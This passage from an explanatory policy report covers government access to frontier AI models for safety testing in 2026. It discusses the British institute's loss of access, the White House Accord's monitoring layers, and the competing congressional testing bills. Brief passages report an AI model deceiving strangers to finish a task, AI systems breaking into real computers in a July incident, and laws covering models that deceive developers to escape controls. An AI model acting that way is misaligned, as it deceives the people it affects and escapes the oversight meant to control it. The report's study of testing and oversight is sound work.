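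A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its public statement. It said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies (quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

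| Claim | Who supports it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | AISI's director, in a letter; Anthropic limited the model to American organisations | Yes |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for an American review | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg | No |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's unnamed sources | No |
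| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's reading of events; Anthropic said only that it was coordinating wider access with the government | No |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Britain's AI minister | Yes |

Officials from both governments separately described the request to reporters, so it was probably real. The reason for Anthropic's decision is less certain. The company had lost two products to export controls in June, so it already had reason to be cautious about sending a hacking model abroad, even without a formal request. None of these reports names an OpenAI model that AISI failed to get.

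The official's description of a settled policy is difficult to assess. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits a US-first rule only if American testers had already finished with it. None of the reports suggests that the July incident prompted the request, though CNA linked the White House's concern to a series of cases in which AI systems had broken into real computers. The loss of access may have mattered less at that moment than it seemed, because AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests for most of September. With access, it could still have examined the model's safeguards or alignment.

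Politico's story came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations two days earlier. Burnham had gone to New York to promote AISI as a leading body in AI safety and to argue for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### Access returns

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said that conversations with the United States had made him very confident that Britain would be able to test new models, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

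Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the companies in Politico's report. His announcement therefore did not prove that the White House had changed its position on OpenAI or Anthropic. Better evidence came eleven days later in AISI's investigation of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues had run Mythos 5.1 through their 100 scenarios three times, with its hacking filters off and its full written reasoning visible. AISI had therefore eventually received deep access to the withheld model. The date it received access, and whether American agencies had to finish first, are not public.

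### How much a dependent institute can do

The companies had been slow to share their models with AISI in 2024. In 2026, even a willing company might have been unable to cooperate because its own government objected, a problem AISI cannot solve through good relations with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The US government has a reasonable argument for getting access first. A new hacking model can reveal flaws in American systems, and each additional organisation that uses it before those flaws are repaired adds some risk. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American networks can also delay repairs to British ones. The British government made a similar point when it said the risks "do not stop at national borders". Giving AISI access is also safer than giving it to most customers, because AISI's job is to find and report dangers, although the July incident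 weakened that argument.

The harm from a US-first rule depends on timing. British testers could still do useful work if AISI received a model as soon as the 30-day American review under Trump's June order ended and the developer waited another three weeks before general release. If the developer released the model to everyone as soon as the review ended, AISI would be testing a product already on sale.

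Some critics of voluntary testing want Parliament to give AISI a legal right of access. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed this in 2024, and Labour's promised AI bill, which has yet to appear, might have provided it. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also called on governments to adopt binding rules and independent oversight. A right of access would help much more against a reluctant company than against a foreign government. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but nobody was selling Mythos 5.1 there. If the Commerce Department used export controls again, an American developer that obeyed British law could be committing a crime at home.

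UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on the day of Narayan's announcement. In it, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would instead help industry and other governments agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards. One of its partners is CAISSI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. This approach needs no new law and gives Washington little to object to. However, AISI bases its claim to be heard on three years of testing frontier models, and that experience would soon be out of date if it lost access to them.

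AISI could also concentrate on open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which it can test without anyone's permission. But these models lag behind the best closed models at hacking, so if AISI tested only them, it would learn about each new danger after the Americans did.

Britain's best bargaining position may be that AISI finds things others miss. AISI showed that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers to finish a task, which Anthropic had not seen in its own tests, and then published results that ranked the model worst of eight. Anthropic cooperated with the investigation anyway. Most of what AISI learned came from later simulated replays that put nobody at risk, though a sceptic could answer that it made the original discovery only because its controls were too loose. American officials have reason to want a second team that can do this work. In October, Narayan expressed confidence based on conversations.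 Britain could ask, in return for AISI's work, for a written arrangement that limits the length of the American review and gives AISI the model on the day the review ends.

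## Company self-policing or a legal duty to be tested (2024 to December 2026)

A written arrangement between Britain and the United States would still depend on goodwill, as most government testing has since 2023. Legislators have been trying to replace that goodwill with legal requirements. By December 2026 the European Union had given its AI Office the right to inspect models, and three American states had passed laws on transparency, incident reports or audits. Britain's promised bill had not appeared, and none of the several bills in the US Congress had become law.

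### Britain's missing bill

Labour had promised binding rules during the election, but its new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. The government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but listed no AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

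The plan was modest, since the leading developers had already agreed to work with AISI and the law would mainly have stopped them from withdrawing. Ministers still postponed it twice in 2025, first reportedly to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration, and then because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. That bill had to wait for the next session of Parliament, but the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include it.

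Once copyright was added, a testing duty that developers might have accepted became part of their bitter dispute with the creative industries. The duty was also easy to put off while AISI was getting most of the models it wanted to test.

### The European Union's right to inspect

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

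The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties. Under the Act, EU officials can:

- demand documents and other information from the developer
- evaluate a model themselves, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied or if they are investigating a systemic risk
- demand access to the model for that evaluation, including its source code
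- tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. By early December, they were still too new to show whether the threat of a fine gets testers better access than a voluntary agreement does.

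The Act does not require an official evaluation before a model is released, but the developer can face an inspection later. Companies must comply whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe.

### Three American states

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. Two of these bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law in 2025. Both require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents.

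Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Thousands of small frauds committed with a model's help might therefore fall outside the definition, however much the victims lost in total. The state laws cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but a federal draft of June 2026 left those cases out.

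Illinois's SB 315 went further in 2026 by adding third-party audits to similar transparency rules. The state's House passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* interpreted their support as a sign that they did not expect the audits to be a heavy burden.

They may be right, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, and a company with a weak policy can pass. None of the three laws requires a developer to give a model to government testers, and compulsory outside testing was still only an idea for future state laws when the Illinois House voted. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses the separate problem that anyone could call themselves an AI auditor.

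The states acted even though the federal government had opposed their efforts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless described an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Each new state law also made a federal deal harder to reach, since safety campaigners were unlikely to give up audits in Illinois in exchange for transparency rules alone.

### The White House Accord

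Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American centre, did not sign.

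*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord's four layers of control. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for implementing them, CNA reported.

| Layer | Its task | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
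| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form it by 31 December |
| Independent external auditor | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work properly | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the team and the auditor, and receive their reports | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January |

The Accord is better organised than the White House commitments of July 2023, because it assigns someone to check each company's controls and someone on the board to hear the result. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the four layers gives a government tester access to a model. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

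On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI added "Super Intelligence" to its name that autumn and became CAISSI, but gained no new powers. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a commerce secretary can rename it or rewrite its mandate without a vote, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

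On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

### Three bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill started as the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 270 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published on 4 June 2026. It would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it over three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it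 overrode so much state law.

Trahan and Obernolte then divided the draft. As of September, the House Science Committee had approved its share of the package, but nothing had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a tougher version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Obernolte had not signed on to this version.

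Two rival proposals appeared within two weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three proposals. The table is based mainly on that comparison, but some details of FRONTIER come from accounts of the July version.

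| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Continuing assessment of the largest developers, including of models they use internally | Before release | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
| Power to block release | Emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
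| Liability | None reported | None reported | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Effect on state law | Overrides only weaker state laws | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Leaves stronger state laws alone |
| Start date | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) | None reported | Emergency powers almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |

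None of the three was law at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ most in what would happen to a model that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless officials had grounds for an emergency order, and would face no binding federal safety standards. SAFE is in between, as the government would set standards and could stop a model that failed them.

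SAFE also covers models that a company never releases, which matters because a developer can use a model for its own research long before any customer sees it. Under the bill, officials could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No government has used a power like this. Enforcing it would require an agreed measure of ability, which existing tests do not provide. CAISI's estimates of how far one model trails another, for example, depend on which tests it uses.

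A fourth bill stays closer to the system Trump set up in June. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model has serious hacking abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

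This would fix two faults in the June order by adding biological weapons and setting out what happens when time runs out, but it would not resolve the NSA's dual role.

### Government testers or private ones

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors, which does not yet exist, because there are only about five frontier developers.

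The arithmetic supports this, at least for now. Suppose that five developers each submit six models a year and every review takes 30 days. That makes 30 reviews, or 900 days of reviewing, so on an average day

900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

reviews would be under way. If every review ran to 60 days, the figure would be about five. An agency with a few good teams could manage that, though releases tend to come in bunches and each would need specialists in several subjects.

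But a government team can also run out of money or staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a compulsory review is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. A shortage would delay releases under MONITOR and let models through untested under Gottheimer's bill.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, warned that if only a handful of private assessors qualified, long waits for an appointment could have the same effect as a ban. FRONTIER's sponsors had anticipated some of this. The July version would require a licensed assessor only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, and a congressional watchdog would check the assessor market every year for shortages and conflicts of interest.

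Those thresholds protect start-ups, but they are based on a company's size rather than its model's capabilities. A small laboratory that built a very capable hacking model would face only the lighter rules. Gottheimer's approach, reviewing the model itself, is better matched to the danger, although a start-up would then have to pass the same review as Google.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed combining government and independent testing. Under her plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write the standards, government and independent testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check the safeguards before release. This would be expensive, but a company would find it harder to rely on a friendly auditor if government testers also examined the model.

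### The case for keeping tests voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing point first to its speed. The Accord's signatories agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks models can complete would grow in 18 months by a factor of

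2^(18 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 14

so some of the rules might be out of date on the day they took effect. Hashim and colleagues, who favour the bill, consider the delay its biggest problem.

This objection is strong against SAFE's timetable but weaker against legislation in general. Congress could require developers to give testers access from the day a law passed and leave the detailed standards for later. The Accord's speed is also easy to exaggerate, since on 3 December the companies were still promising to form teams and hire auditors.

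Another argument is that cooperation gets testers better access, as the institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 suggests. A company that knows its testers can block a product may let lawyers decide what to hand over. It may also stop recording weaknesses if it can be sued over them, a real risk under SAFE's liability rules.

The companies that cooperate most would probably become more guarded under a statute. For the rest, even grudging compliance with a legal minimum would be an improvement. A law can spell out that minimum, as the EU has done by including source code, and developers could still offer more. The British and American institutes built their relationships with developers without the power to block releases, so the risk that companies become guarded is a stronger argument against creating that power than against a right of access.

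Compulsory testing could also slow innovation, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold back an industry he regards as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. A compulsory American review would not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but other people could still download them.

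The burden of a review depends mainly on its length and whether it ends on time. A 30-day review with a firm end date is a modest burden for a company that spends billions on a model. A licensing process with no deadline would be much worse, especially for a start-up that has to earn money from its first model before its funding runs out.

### The case for a legal duty

Schiff's main argument for legislation is that a company that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even executives who want tests have a reason to cut them short. Schiff called this a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A law that applies to every company would remove much of that disadvantage. Schiff (2026) also wanted independent monitors inside every company, according to *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress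 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

The uneven response to the Seoul commitments supports Schiff's argument. In the United States, no law requires a developer to sign the Accord or make a testing agreement with CAISI.

The Accord's signatories, who are competitors, plan to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring warned could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a public agency set the standards under a statute, the companies would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

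A statute could also protect developers from the government. Lutnick issued his June order against Fable 5 without published criteria, a deadline or a hearing. The July version of FRONTIER would allow emergency restrictions but provide for an administrative review and some access to the courts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended that version, including its power to suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model.

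A company's protection depends on how the bill is drafted. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE's sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as targeted. But if a bill lets a commerce secretary decide what is "unacceptably dangerous" without defining it, a secretary with a grudge would have a more secure legal basis than Lutnick had. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. That would improve a company's position only if the system came with published standards and a right of appeal.

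Laws also tend to last longer than executive orders such as Biden's, which Trump revoked. Parliament or Congress can repeal a law, and a hostile minister can underfund a regulator, but either takes more effort than revoking an order.

Still, a weak law can be worse than none. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for compulsory testing. A national law could do similar damage by replacing stronger state rules. The July version of FRONTIER would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, while the November version would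 override only less stringent ones.

The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for compulsory approval. A right to examine every frontier model is useful even while testers disagree about what the results mean. A regulator that has to approve or reject each model needs a defensible line between acceptable and dangerous, and neither the institutes nor the companies have agreed on one. An emergency power to stop a model is easier to justify, because officials would have to identify a particular danger and could let the model return once the developer had addressed it.

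### Votes in the next Congress

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a vote in December. On 4 December the Associated Press reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI).

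The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to write bills and help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions. Public opinion supports them, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

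The Democrats cannot pass a law with those majorities alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House, about 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in a full Senate, about 11 more than they have.
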